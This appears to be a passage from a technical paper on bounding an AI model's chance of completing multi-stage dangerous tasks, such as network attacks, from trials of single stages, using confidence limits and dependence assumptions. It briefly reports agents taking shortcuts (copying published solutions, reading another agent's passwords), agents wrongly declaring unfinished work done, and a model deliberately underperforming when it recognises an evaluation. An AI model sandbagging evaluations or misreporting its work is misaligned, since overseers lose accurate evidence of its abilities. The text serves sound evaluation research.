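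The hidden coin did not cause this problem because fresh trials at the second stage have coins too, and the measured rate includes the favourable ones. But knowledge gained during the first stage is missing from every second-stage trial unless the evaluator supplies it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), criticises benchmarks that test one stage at a time because their designers set the initial conditions by hand and cut off the information that would pass between stages in a real attack. *Handoff Debt* (2026) describes how a coding agent that takes over unfinished work with too little explanation inspects files again, repeats checks and has to guess what its predecessor intended.

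An evaluator can't assume that adding helpful-looking information to a prepared state will make it easier for every model. Shao and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash a short message in the middle of a run explaining which services used the web protocol HTTP and which used SSH, a protocol for remote login. With this guidance, 95.4% of runs found the generated value, compared with 65.5% of runs that received an equally long message without it. The guidance had the opposite effect on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

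Taking over someone else's work can also raise or lower a model's chance of success. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through software repairs. The table shows the share of repairs that passed the tests when one Claude model worked alone and when it took over from the other. In the last column, the model taking over received the edited files but not the record of how the other model had produced them.

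| Model that finishes the work | Alone | Takes over files and record | Takes over files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, after the weaker Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, after the stronger Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

If a human expert's solution acts like the work of a stronger model, it will tend to raise a weak model's stage rates and make the bound too high, which is the safe direction for an inability argument. Liu and Qian found a similar pattern in their household tasks. The model trained on demonstrations completed the task from 43.8% of the states it had reached itself and 58.6% of those the better model had reached, although all were two actions from success. The first figure rests on only 16 states, but a second set of tasks gave 31.6% and 53.1%. The results for Opus suggest that a capable model may have more trouble with a state prepared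 by someone less capable.

The largest drops come from starting states that contain hidden mistakes. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents the same requests and hidden tests from two starting points, the original code and the code left by another agent that had wrongly declared the job done. On one of two sets of tasks, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower with the inherited code than with the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell from 72.2% to 20.0%, even though the median inherited version already passed 98.4% of the tests. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start.

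A prepared state the evaluator has checked should not contain such mistakes, so drops of this size are unlikely in careful stage trials. But real runs may well carry undetected mistakes from one stage into the next. In that case the prepared state is easier than the real one, so the weakest-link bound errs on the safe side by being too high.

The starting state also includes the time allowed. If a trial allows one attempt that succeeds with probability 0.1, and a real run leaves room for five, the model's probability of passing that stage could be as high as 0.5, or 0.41 if the attempts are independent. For step 2 to hold, each trial should allow at least as many attempts, messages and tokens as a full run could have left at that point.

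### Routes that skip a stage

Step 1 fails if a run can complete the task without passing the weakest stage. Evaluators often take their stages from one known solution. For example, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) derives the checkpoints for each hacking challenge from a published write-up. Those checkpoints fit because each challenge in that evaluation has a single solution path, but a real company network may have more than one.

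Even in test environments, agents find other ways in. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that collected 19 of the 27 flags on a practice network by looking up published solutions instead of breaking in. In another experiment, the attacking agent read the defending agent's instructions, which contained administrator passwords for every machine the defender managed. A stage trial that measures how well a model gains administrator rights by exploiting a software flaw is irrelevant to a run in which the model finds the password in a file.

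If the evaluator knows the other route, the bound is easy to correct. A successful run must take one of the two routes, so the end-to-end rate is at most the sum of their weakest-link bounds. If the weakest stages have pass rates of 0.05 and 0.02, for example, the end-to-end rate is at most 0.07. If the routes share a stage, that stage's pass rate alone still bounds the end-to-end rate. The term $\delta$ covers routes that nobody has thought of, and stage trials provide no information about how likely those are. The independence product has the same problem because it also assumes that a run must pass every listed stage.

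### Pass criteria that the task does not require

Step 1 can also fail when a run does everything the task needs but not everything the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues graded the same full runs in two ways. Strict grading required a correct answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end, while lenient grading checked only the final answer. On a task about quantities of the refrigerant freon, GPT-4o succeeded in 58% of 100 runs under strict grading and 91% under lenient grading.

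The difference is large enough to make the weakest-link bound fail. The freon task had two milestones, and the milestone method's estimate for the whole task was 0.556. That estimate is the product of the two milestone rates, so the lower rate can't exceed the square root of 0.556, about 0.75. The weakest-link bound from those trials would have been at most 75%, but the model got the final answer right 91% of the time. Dependence between the milestones can't explain this, because the bound already allows for any dependence. The model must have reached correct final answers in runs that the milestone grading counted as failures.

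An evaluator can pass a run at each stage that it ends in a state from which the rest of the task is possible, regardless of its method or whether it reported the expected intermediate result. This looser grading may raise the measured pass rate, and therefore the bound, but it ensures that a run that completes the task isn't counted as failing any stage.

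## Confidence limits on the weakest link from failed trials

The weakest-link bound assumes that the lowest stage success rate is known, but an evaluator can only estimate it from the number of trials and passes. A usable bound on the end-to-end success rate must therefore allow for sampling error as well as any dependence between stages.

### Pooling the failures

The simplest case is an all-failure record, in which every trial at every tested stage failed. Suppose the model's probability of completing the whole task is above some value $\theta$. By the weakest-link bound, its success rate at every stage is then also above $\theta$. Each trial therefore fails with probability below $1-\theta$, and $N$ independent trials all fail with probability below $(1-\theta)^N$, however the evaluator divided them among the stages.

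Let $\alpha$ be the error rate the evaluator will accept, such as 2.5% for a 97.5% confidence limit. Setting $(1-\theta)^N$ equal to $\alpha$ gives the limit:

$$P(\text{end-to-end success}) \le 1 - \alpha^{1/N}.$$

$N$ is the total number of failed trials across all stages. The limit is the same as for $N$ failed runs of the whole task, and it holds for any dependence between stages. It still requires everything the weakest-link bound requires, including the transport assumption.

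For large $N$ the limit is close to $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$, which is about $3/N$ at 95% confidence and $3.7/N$ at 97.5%. Medical statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three and use it to bound the risk of complications that no patient in a trial has had. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

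Pooling works because a high end-to-end rate requires a high rate at every stage. A stage with a success rate of 0.2 would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so ten failures at one stage don't rule out that rate. But if all four stages had a rate of 0.2, they would fail forty times in a row in only about one in 7,500 evaluations. The pooled limit therefore applies to the lowest stage rate. Any one stage might still have a rate as high as 0.31, as long as the others are lower.

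### The four-by-ten record recalculated

On the "Implement paper" task, two Gemini models each failed all ten trials at each of four stages. With $N = 40$ and $\alpha = 0.025$, the limit is 0.088, or about 1 in 11, whatever the dependence between stages.

If the evaluator may multiply stage rates, the same forty failures give a far smaller upper limit. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues look for the largest product among all sets of four rates under which forty failures would have at least a 2.5% chance. The product is largest when all four rates equal 0.0881, which gives $0.0881^4$, or about 1 in 16,600. Unequal rates give a smaller product. For example, if one stage had a rate of 0.2 and the other three had equal rates, those three could be no higher than 0.047 each, and the product would be at most about 1 in 47,000.

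The two limits differ by a factor of about 1,460. The smaller one covers a single run and holds only if the cap on each stage's success rate applies regardless of what happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, if every failure sends the model back to the start, it could make 166 independent runs before its total chance of completing the task reached 1 in 100. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that 1-in-100 limit for only ten attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. The larger limit, which assumes nothing about the dependence between stages, is already above 1 in 100 for one run.

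The bound originally published for this record, 1 in 2,700, is a Bayesian credible bound, so it depends on the uniform priors and has no guaranteed error rate. Although it is larger than 1 in 16,600, it is not a more cautious version of the same bound.

The priors matter a good deal. Before any trial, a person with uniform priors on four stages would already be 97.5% sure that the product of the rates is below 0.34. If the evaluator divided the task into ten stages instead, the same person would be 97.5% sure that the product is below 0.0083.

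Most of the gap between 1 in 2,700 and 1 in 11 nevertheless comes from multiplying the four rates. The same uniform priors can give a Bayesian bound on the lowest rate. After ten failures, each rate exceeds $x$ with probability $(1-x)^{11}$, so all four exceed it with probability $(1-x)^{44}$, which falls to 2.5% at $x = 0.080$. Keeping the priors but not multiplying the rates therefore gives a bound of about 1 in 12, close to the confidence limit.

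### When the model passes some stages

Capable models rarely fail every trial, because they usually pass the easier stages. The evaluator therefore has to rely mainly on the stage that is hardest for the model, and it matters whether they chose that stage before or after seeing the results.

If the evaluator names one stage in advance and the model fails all ten trials there, the 97.5% upper confidence limit on that stage's success rate is $1 - 0.025^{1/10} = 0.31$. The end-to-end success rate can't exceed the stage's rate, so the same limit applies to it, whatever the results at the other stages.

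If an evaluator runs ten trials at each of four stages and then picks a stage with no passes, 0.31 is too low an upper limit for that stage's pass rate, because any of the four stages could have had no passes by chance. If all four true pass rates were 0.31, at least one stage would show no passes in almost 10% of evaluations, nearly four times the intended error rate of 2.5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error equally among the stages, so each stage gets 0.625% and the limit rises to $1 - 0.00625^{1/10} = 0.40$.

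The table compares these designs with two others that use forty trials. The last column gives the chance of getting the required record in the UNEVEN task, whose true stage rates are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. In designs where the evaluator names a stage, the evaluator names the last one.

| Design | Record required | 97.5% limit | Chance of that record in UNEVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trials at one stage named in advance | 0 of 10 | 0.31 | 60% |
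| 10 trials at each of four stages, stage picked afterwards | 0 of 10 at any stage | 0.40 | 61% |
| 10 trials at each of four stages, pooled | 0 of 40 | 0.088 | practically zero |
| 40 trials at one stage named in advance | 0 of 40 | 0.088 | 13% |

Spreading forty trials over four stages never gives a tighter limit than running all forty at one stage. The two designs give the same limit if the model fails every trial, but trials at any stages it passes contribute little. An evaluator with a good idea of which stage is hardest should therefore name that stage and concentrate the trials there.

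The evaluator can get a useful limit without a clean record, which has only a 13% chance. For a stage named in advance, the limit after a few passes is the success rate at which that many passes or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance. The last stage of the UNEVEN task has a true success rate of 0.05, so forty trials would give two passes on average. Two passes give a limit of 0.17, and even six give 0.30, slightly lower than the limit from ten trials with no passes. The model would get six passes or fewer more than 99% of the time.

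Naming the wrong stage makes the limit looser, but the limit is still valid because the end-to-end rate can't exceed the rate at any stage. If the evaluator of the UNEVEN task named the third stage instead, forty trials would give about twelve passes and a limit of about 0.47. A small pilot can reduce the risk of naming the wrong stage. The evaluator might run four trials at each stage, choose the stage that looks hardest, and then test it with 24 new trials, leaving the pilot results out of the calculation. If all 24 fail, the limit is 0.14, and it needs no correction because the new trials played no part in the choice of stage.

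An evaluator with no idea which stage is hardest may prefer to spread the trials across the stages. They would claim an upper limit of 0.088 on the end-to-end rate if all forty trials fail, and 0.40 if some trials succeed but at least one stage has no passes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that a rule that can also certify a limit after a pass needs its own check of the error rate, and this rule passes. If the true end-to-end rate is between 0.088 and 0.40, only the lower limit can be wrong, and forty failures would happen less than 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is above 0.40, both limits are wrong, but the evaluator claims either one only when some stage has no passes, and the correction keeps the chance of that below 2.5%. The evaluator must write the rule down before the trials begin.

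Trials that pass can also be pooled. If the end-to-end rate were above $\theta$, the total number of passes in $N$ trials would tend to be at least as large as in $N$ trials with success rate $\theta$. One pass in forty, at any stage, therefore gives a limit of 0.13. To keep the limit at 0.088 with one pass, the evaluator would have to plan 61 trials. Pooling is useful when the model fails nearly every trial. In the UNEVEN task, by contrast, forty trials spread evenly across the stages would give 18 or 19 passes, and the pooled limit would be above 0.6.

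### Restarts and trials that fail together

Developers sometimes respond to a pass by retraining the model and testing it again. If they keep doing this and count only the last batch of trials, they will eventually get a batch with no passes even if the retraining has no effect. A model with a pass rate of 0.088 at every stage has a 2.5% chance of failing all forty trials in one batch, but a 22% chance of doing so at least once in ten batches.

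Engineers who test safety software are also tempted to discard earlier results after fixing a bug. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright (1997) that it is more cautious to keep the earlier record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. For an AI evaluation, this would mean counting the passes from before the model was retrained.

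The limit also assumes that the trials are independent. Starting each trial afresh usually ensures this, but trials can still fail for a shared reason. Every trial could fail because a tool in the test environment is faulty, or because the model recognises the evaluation and deliberately underperforms, a possibility Kaur (2026) raises in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model such clustering with two parameters. One is the overall rate of the event the tester hopes not to see, which in an AI evaluation is a pass. The other is the probability that one such event is immediately followed by another. If an AI model passes 8.8% of trials overall, but half of its passes are immediately followed by another pass, it has a 13% chance of failing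 forty trials in a row, compared with 2.5% if the trials are independent. With this clustering, the upper limit on the pass rate after forty failures would rise from 0.088 to about 0.15.

In the extreme case, all trials have the same outcome, so forty thousand failures provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao find that even a small suspicion of this can undermine the evidence from a long run of successful tests. They consider an assessor who initially sees a 5% chance that test results cluster and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that. As successful tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the software first grows, then levels off and finally falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures begins to suggest that the tests can't detect them.

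*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a follow-up, finds that a record with some failures can sometimes justify more confidence than one with none. An AI evaluator can partly address this worry by giving the same trials to a stronger model. If the stronger model passes some of them, the test environment can record a pass, though the weaker model could still be underperforming deliberately.

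### Why no dependence-free rule needs fewer runs

A short proof shows that no analysis can get an upper limit below 0.088 from forty failures without an assumption about how the stages depend on each other.

Consider any rule that uses the results of $n$ runs, each a stage trial or an attempt at the whole task, and sometimes certifies that the end-to-end rate is at most $\theta$. Suppose the rule always certifies a particular model, such as one that fails everything. A second model could behave exactly like the first, except that it would pass every stage in a randomly chosen fraction of its runs slightly greater than $\theta$.

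The second model's end-to-end rate is above $\theta$, so certifying it would be an error. But with probability of almost $(1-\theta)^n$, none of the $n$ runs in the test is one of the exceptional ones. The evaluator then sees the same results as from the first model, and the rule certifies. A rule that is wrong at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time must therefore satisfy

$$(1-\theta)^n \le \alpha.$$

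The pooled limit meets this condition exactly, so any rule that always certifies a hopeless model needs at least as many runs to give the same guarantee. A rule that certifies such a model only half the time can use somewhat fewer, because the condition becomes $(1-\theta)^n \le 2\alpha$.

The proof holds whatever the evaluator observes in each run. Even if every run revealed how the model would do at all four stages, the exceptional runs would be missing from the data just as often. Choosing each stage based on earlier results doesn't help either, because every earlier result was a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the same kind of argument to find the minimum number of trials when rates may be multiplied. They compare a model that always fails with a dangerous one that happens to produce the same record.

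To certify a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 97.5% confidence, an evaluator needs about 36,900 failed runs. If the four stage rates may be multiplied, it is enough to show that the highest rate all four could share is about 0.1, which takes 36 failures, nine at each stage. The assumption that permits multiplication therefore reduces the number of trials needed by a factor of about a thousand. It also rules out a model that nearly always fails but, once in 10,000 runs, finds something that gets it through the whole task. Such a model would fail all 36 trials 99.6% of the time.

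Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft and reactor software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Engineers can make such software safer by having separate teams write three versions of the program and using the majority output. The system then fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails on about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that without independence, engineers have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which would take as much testing as measuring a single program as reliable as the whole system.

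They also show why a long test without joint failures can't establish independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate were once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a century and most likely see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions are independent, even though joint failures are about 1,000 times more frequent than independence implies.

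Even 36,900 failures don't show that a model's success rate is far below the limit. Kaur measures evidence by how far a clean record should shift the odds between two rates. Applied to stage trials, Kaur's formula implies that 36,900 failures raise the odds of a 1 in 20,000 success rate, relative to 1 in 10,000, by a factor of only about six. Raising them by a factor of forty would take about 73,800 failures.

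Kaur suggests replacing passive tests with procedures that separate dangerous models from safe ones more sharply. In an invented example, a procedure brings out harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to do so once, that gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without harmful behaviour in a passive test, where the rates are 1 in 1,000 for dangerous models and 1 in 2,000 for safe ones. The lower limit on the number of runs still applies, because the example assumes that any dangerous model would succeed 90% of the time. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 runs falls into neither group. To exclude it, an evaluator has to argue that such models don't occur, or that a better procedure would make them succeed much more often.

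### The same result for software components

Reliability engineers have also worked out what they can infer about a system from tests of its parts. Before Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station opened, testers put its computerised protection system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that it would fail at most once in 1,000. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, note that testers at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C had the hardware for only one component. They asked what one could infer about a complete system from failure-free tests of separate components, without assuming that the components fail independently.

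For a system that fails only when all its components fail, the upper limit on the failure probability is $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$, where $N$ is the total number of component tests. The limit is the same however the tests are divided among the components, and $N$ tests of the complete system would give the same limit. The worst case is a shared fault that makes all the components fail on the same inputs.

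A multi-stage task has the same structure as a system that fails only if every component fails, because the model completes the task only if it passes every stage. A component failure corresponds to the model passing a stage, so a component test with no failures corresponds to a failed stage trial.

The method also covers systems that can fail in more than one way, so it is useful for tasks with several known routes. $N$ in the formula becomes the smallest number of tests on any set of components whose joint failure would make the system fail. For an AI task, this is the smallest number of failed trials on any one route. Suppose an attacker can get into a network either by exploiting a software flaw or by guessing a password, and must then copy the data without setting off an alarm. Forty failed trials at the copying stage would all count toward $N$, because both routes pass through it. If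 the routes shared no stage, the evaluator would have to divide the trials between them, and twenty failures on each route would give a limit of about 0.18. Forty failures on one route and none on the other would give no limit.

When many routes overlap, the best division of trials is harder to work out. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, find it by linear programming. Their example has five components and four combinations of failures that make the system fail. The best plan gives 40% of the tests to the one component that can cause system failure alone, 20% to each of three others, and none to the fifth. An evaluator could use the same calculation to decide which stages to leave untested, but it would account only for the listed routes.

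### What stage trials still save

Without an assumption about dependence, a failed trial of one stage lowers the upper confidence limit on the model's chance of completing the task exactly as much as a failed run of the whole task, and it may cost much less. If one stage takes a twentieth of a full run, 36,900 trials of that stage would cost about $92,000 and take a little over a year of running time. The same number of full runs would cost about $1.8 million and take about 22 years.

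Testing one stage alone saves the most work when that stage comes late, since a full run has to get through everything before it. It saves nothing if the stage comes first and full runs stop as soon as the model fails. The evaluator also has to prepare only one kind of starting state and one grader. But if every trial starts from the same prepared state, any quirk or mistake in that state affects all the results.

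An evaluator can pool failed full runs with failed stage trials, because a model with an end-to-end success rate above $\theta$ would fail either kind of trial with probability below $1-\theta$. With ten failed full runs already recorded, the evaluator needs only thirty failed stage trials to reach an upper limit of 0.088.

Trials of a single stage take less work than full runs, but the model may pass them more often than it completes the task. In the UNEVEN task, the model passes the last stage 5% of the time, so no number of trials of that stage can be expected to bring the limit below 0.05. If the stages are independent, the model completes only 0.8% of full runs, and enough full runs would show a rate close to that.

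A stage can support a very low limit only if the model almost never passes it. Failing 36,900 trials in a row gives a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the model has at least an even chance of doing so only if its success rate at that stage is about 1 in 53,000 or less.

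## Assumptions about the direction and strength of dependence

If a model passes every stage fairly often, the weakest-link bound stays high however many trials the evaluator runs. In the EQUAL task, where all four stage rates are 0.1, the bound is 0.1 and the independence product is 0.0001. To justify a limit between the two, a developer has to assume something about how successes at different stages depend on each other. The calculations below treat the stage rates as exactly known, so only this assumption changes the bound.

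### Positive and negative dependence

Two stages are positively dependent if a run that would pass one is at least as likely as the average run to pass the other, so that $P(\text{pass both}) \ge p_1 p_2$. They are negatively dependent if the inequality is reversed, and independent stages satisfy both definitions. Erich Lehmann's *Some Concepts of Dependence* (1966) gives the version for numerical quantities, in which the inequality must hold for every pair of thresholds. For an AI evaluation, that would mean every choice of pass marks.

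Esary, Proschan and Walkup extended the idea to any number of quantities in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). Take any two functions of the quantities that never fall when one of the quantities rises. The quantities are associated if two such functions never have a negative covariance. Score each stage 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. "Passed the first three stages" and "passed the fourth" are both functions of this kind, so under association a run passes all four at least as often as the product of those two probabilities. Splitting the first three stages in the same way, and then the first two, gives

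$$P(\text{end-to-end success}) \ge p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k.$$

Independent quantities are associated, and so are any non-decreasing functions of them. If each run has some level of skill, plus separate luck at each stage, and more skill or luck never turns a pass into a failure, then the stages are associated. An evaluator could therefore support positive dependence by arguing that nothing that helps a run at one stage hurts it at another. That argument would fail for an agent that has to choose between scanning a network loudly and staying hidden.

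Assuming positive dependence raises the lower bound for EQUAL from 0 to 0.0001 but leaves the upper bound at 0.1. The upper bound doesn't change because it is reached when the same tenth of runs pass every stage, which is a case of positive dependence. The assumption is therefore useful only for refuting a claim that the model can't complete the task. With stage rates of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7, it raises the lower bound on the end-to-end rate from 0.25 to 0.43.

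Only negative dependence brings the upper bound down to the product, and with more than two stages it isn't enough for every pair of stages to be negatively dependent. Suppose that 1% of runs pass all four stages of EQUAL, 9% pass only the first, another 9% pass only the second, and likewise for the third and fourth, while the remaining 63% pass none. Each stage has a rate of 0.1, and 1% of runs pass any given pair, as they would if the two stages were independent. But the end-to-end rate is 0.01, a hundred times the product. The evaluator needs the stronger assumption that passing all the earlier stages never raises the chance of passing the next one above its stage rate. The chain rule then gives the product as an upper bound.

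### Shared budgets of time or tokens

The most natural source of negative dependence is a limit on the whole run, such as a token limit, because tokens an agent uses on the first stage are unavailable for the second. Suppose half of all runs of a two-stage task put most of their effort into the first stage, passing it with probability 0.18 and the second with probability 0.02. The other half do the reverse. Each stage then has an overall pass rate of 0.1. If the stages are independent within each half, the end-to-end rate is $0.18 \times 0.02 = 0.0036$, about a third of the 0.01 given by multiplying the two overall rates.

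A shared budget can also produce positive dependence. Suppose instead that half of all runs work efficiently and pass either stage with probability 0.18, while the other half waste tokens and pass either with probability 0.02. The stage rates are again 0.1, but the end-to-end rate is 0.0164 rather than the 0.01 expected under independence. This is because nine-tenths of the runs that pass the first stage are efficient, and efficient runs have the most budget left. So a shared budget lowers the end-to-end rate below the product of the stage rates if runs differ mainly in where they spend tokens, and raises it above the product if they differ mainly in how many they waste.

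To support a claim of negative dependence, an evaluator could record how much budget real runs have left at each stage and rerun the later stages with only that much. The reruns would have to start from states that successful runs reached, because dependence is negative only if the loss of budget outweighs any advantage those runs have. A weak model produces few such runs, so the evidence will usually be limited. The developer would also have to show that nobody can buy a larger budget, because an attacker who triples the token limit may remove the negative dependence.

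### A cap on lift

A developer who can't defend negative dependence may still be able to argue that positive dependence is limited. Call the conditional success rate at a stage divided by its stage success rate the lift. If the lift never exceeds $c$ at any stage, the chain rule gives

$$P(\text{end-to-end success}) \le p_1 \times \min(1, c\,p_2) \times \cdots \times \min(1, c\,p_k).$$

For EQUAL, a cap of 2 gives a bound of 0.0008, a cap of 3 gives 0.0027, and a cap of 5 gives 0.0125. With a cap of 10, the bound returns to 0.1. A developer who wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 can allow a lift of up to about 2.15 at each of the last three stages.

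Fairly ordinary differences between runs produce lifts of this size. The lift is 2 in the earlier example where half of all runs are good and pass each stage with probability 0.2, and 5 in the example where only a fifth of runs can pass any stage. Both examples reach the bound exactly when there are four stages.

The formula's result can also exceed the weakest-link bound. For the UNEVEN task, with stage rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, a cap of 2 gives 0.054, although the end-to-end rate can't exceed 0.05. The evaluator should use whichever bound is smaller.

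Arithmetic limits the lift at any stage to 1 divided by the probability of passing all the earlier stages. If nine runs in ten pass the first stage, those runs can't be much better than average, and the lift at the second stage is at most $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. This limit is useful when a task begins with easy stages, but in EQUAL it allows a lift of 10 at the second stage, so the evaluator needs other evidence.

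The evaluator could test how high the success rate at a stage can go under the best conditions by giving the model hints, extra tokens, or notes from a run in which the model understood the target. If no such help raises the rate above 0.3, a cap of 3 is defensible. The argument fails if successful runs have some advantage that the evaluator didn't think to supply.

A constant cap also becomes less believable as the stages get harder. Suppose the stage rates were 0.001 instead of 0.1. With a cap of 3, even runs that had passed every earlier stage would pass the next one at most 0.3% of the time. But if a stage is hard because it requires a rare insight, a run that has the insight may pass it easily, and the lift could be in the hundreds.

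### A small share of aligned runs

Another approach is to assume that nearly all runs behave as if the stages were independent, and to allow for a few in which they stand or fall together. Let $\lambda$ be the share of runs that follow the pattern for the upper bound, with the same stage rates as the rest. The end-to-end rate is then

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{product} + \lambda \times \text{minimum},$$

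where the product and the minimum are those of the stage rates. Suppose that 1% of runs are aligned in this way in the EQUAL task. Out of 100,000 runs, 1,000 are aligned, and a tenth of those, 100 runs, pass every stage. The other 99,000 contribute only about 10 successes. The total is 110, or 0.0011, which is eleven times the product. Even a share of one run in 1,000 doubles the end-to-end rate.

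This example also shows that lift measured early in the task can be misleading. The lift rises from 1.09 at the second stage to 1.8 at the third and 5.5 at the fourth, because a run that has passed more stages is more likely to be aligned. An evaluator who measured 1.09 at the second stage and assumed the same lift at later stages would calculate an end-to-end rate of 0.00013, about an eighth of the true rate.

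The formula assumes that the aligned runs have ordinary stage rates. If the exceptional 1% instead pass every stage, the other runs need a rate of only 1/11 at each stage to keep the average at 0.1, and the end-to-end rate is 0.0101. An evaluator with no evidence about how capable the exceptional runs are should therefore add all of $\lambda$ to the bound, not a tenth of it.

Engineers who study human error in nuclear power stations have a more general version. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a draft handbook on the subject in 1980, with an appendix by the statistician R. G. Easterling on averaging over common causes. The analyst lists the conditions under which people might do the tasks, such as good, fair and poor, estimates how often each occurs, calculates the joint probability within each condition, and averages the results.

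For EQUAL, suppose that 10% of runs have good conditions and pass each stage with probability 0.5, 40% have fair conditions and pass with probability 0.1, and 50% have poor conditions and pass with probability 0.02. The average pass rate is still 0.1 at every stage. If the stages are independent within each condition, the end-to-end rate is 0.0063, which is 63 times the product of the averages (0.0001), and almost all of it comes from the runs with good conditions. An analyst who skipped the list and multiplied the averages would underestimate the end-to-end rate by that factor.

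The evidence for such a model would come from testing every stage under each condition separately. An evaluator can do this for causes that appear in the test records, such as the wording of the prompt, the version of a tool or the agent's initial plan, but not for causes that nobody has noticed. An upper limit on $\lambda$ is a claim about those unnoticed causes. Showing that fewer than 1% of runs are exceptional would take hundreds of runs, and the evaluator would have to be able to tell whether each one was exceptional.

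### Correlation

The correlation coefficient is the most familiar measure of the strength of dependence. For two stages with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

$$P(\text{pass both}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

This formula rearranges the definition of correlation. The first term is the product of the two pass rates, and the second is the covariance of the outcomes when a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. For two stages with pass rates of 0.1, the formula becomes $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. A correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, nearly doubles the joint pass rate from 0.01 to 0.019. The correlation can range from about $-0.11$ to 1 here, with the lower limit set by the fact that the joint rate can't be negative.

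When the two rates differ, the correlation can't reach 1 either. If $p_1$ is the lower rate, its largest possible value is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}.$$

The easiest and hardest stages of UNEVEN have rates of 0.9 and 0.05, so their correlation can't exceed 0.076. At that value every run that would pass the hard stage would also pass the easy one, so the dependence is as strong as it can be. Two stages with rates of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.3 have a coefficient about four times as large, but only 37% of the runs that would pass one stage would pass the other. A developer who argued that UNEVEN's easiest and hardest stages are almost independent because their correlation is only 0.07 would therefore be badly wrong. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that this limit on the coefficient can even make the condition with the weaker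 dependence appear to have the stronger.

With more than two stages, the correlations between pairs don't determine the end-to-end rate. In the pattern where 1% of runs pass all four stages of EQUAL and 36% pass exactly one, every pair of stages has a correlation of zero. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the end-to-end rate can be as high as 1.9%. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) use correlations between an agent's step errors to bound the error from multiplying its step success rates. For a task with many stages, a bound of this kind needs more than pairwise correlations to stay close to the product. Knowing the correlation between passing all the earlier stages and passing the next would be enough.

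To set a correlation between stages, an evaluator needs either runs that attempt both stages or an argument that a value measured on another model or task carries over. An evaluator with such runs can also use the joint success rate without converting it into a correlation or fitting a model of the dependence. Correlations measured among AI agents are sometimes high.

### Graded dependence in nuclear safety

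Nuclear safety analysts have had to choose numbers for the dependence between operators' failures for more than forty years. A serious accident often requires operators to fail at several tasks in a row, just as an AI model has to pass several stages to complete a multi-stage task.

In an example from the NRC's draft handbook, a technician calibrates three instruments. If the technician miscalibrates each one independently with probability 0.01, all three are wrong one time in a million. But the technician first sets up the test equipment, and a mistake there makes all three wrong. Analysts estimated a 0.01 chance of a setup mistake and a 0.1 chance of missing the resulting pattern of errors. All three instruments are then wrong one time in 1,000, a thousand times as often as independence implies.

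The method is known as THERP, for Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in final form in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). The analyst judges whether each task has zero, low, moderate, high or complete dependence on the one before. Each level has a formula for the conditional probability, and the formulas have the same form for a success after a success as for a failure after a failure:

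$$q = p + w(1-p).$$

Here $p$ is the probability without dependence, and $w$ is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The formula moves the probability a fraction $w$ of the way from $p$ to certainty. With low dependence ($w = 1/20$), a stage rate of 0.1 becomes $0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.145$. For the four stages of EQUAL, the end-to-end rate is then $0.1 \times 0.145^3$, or 0.0003. The rate is 0.0012 with moderate dependence, 0.017 with high dependence and 0.1 with complete dependence.

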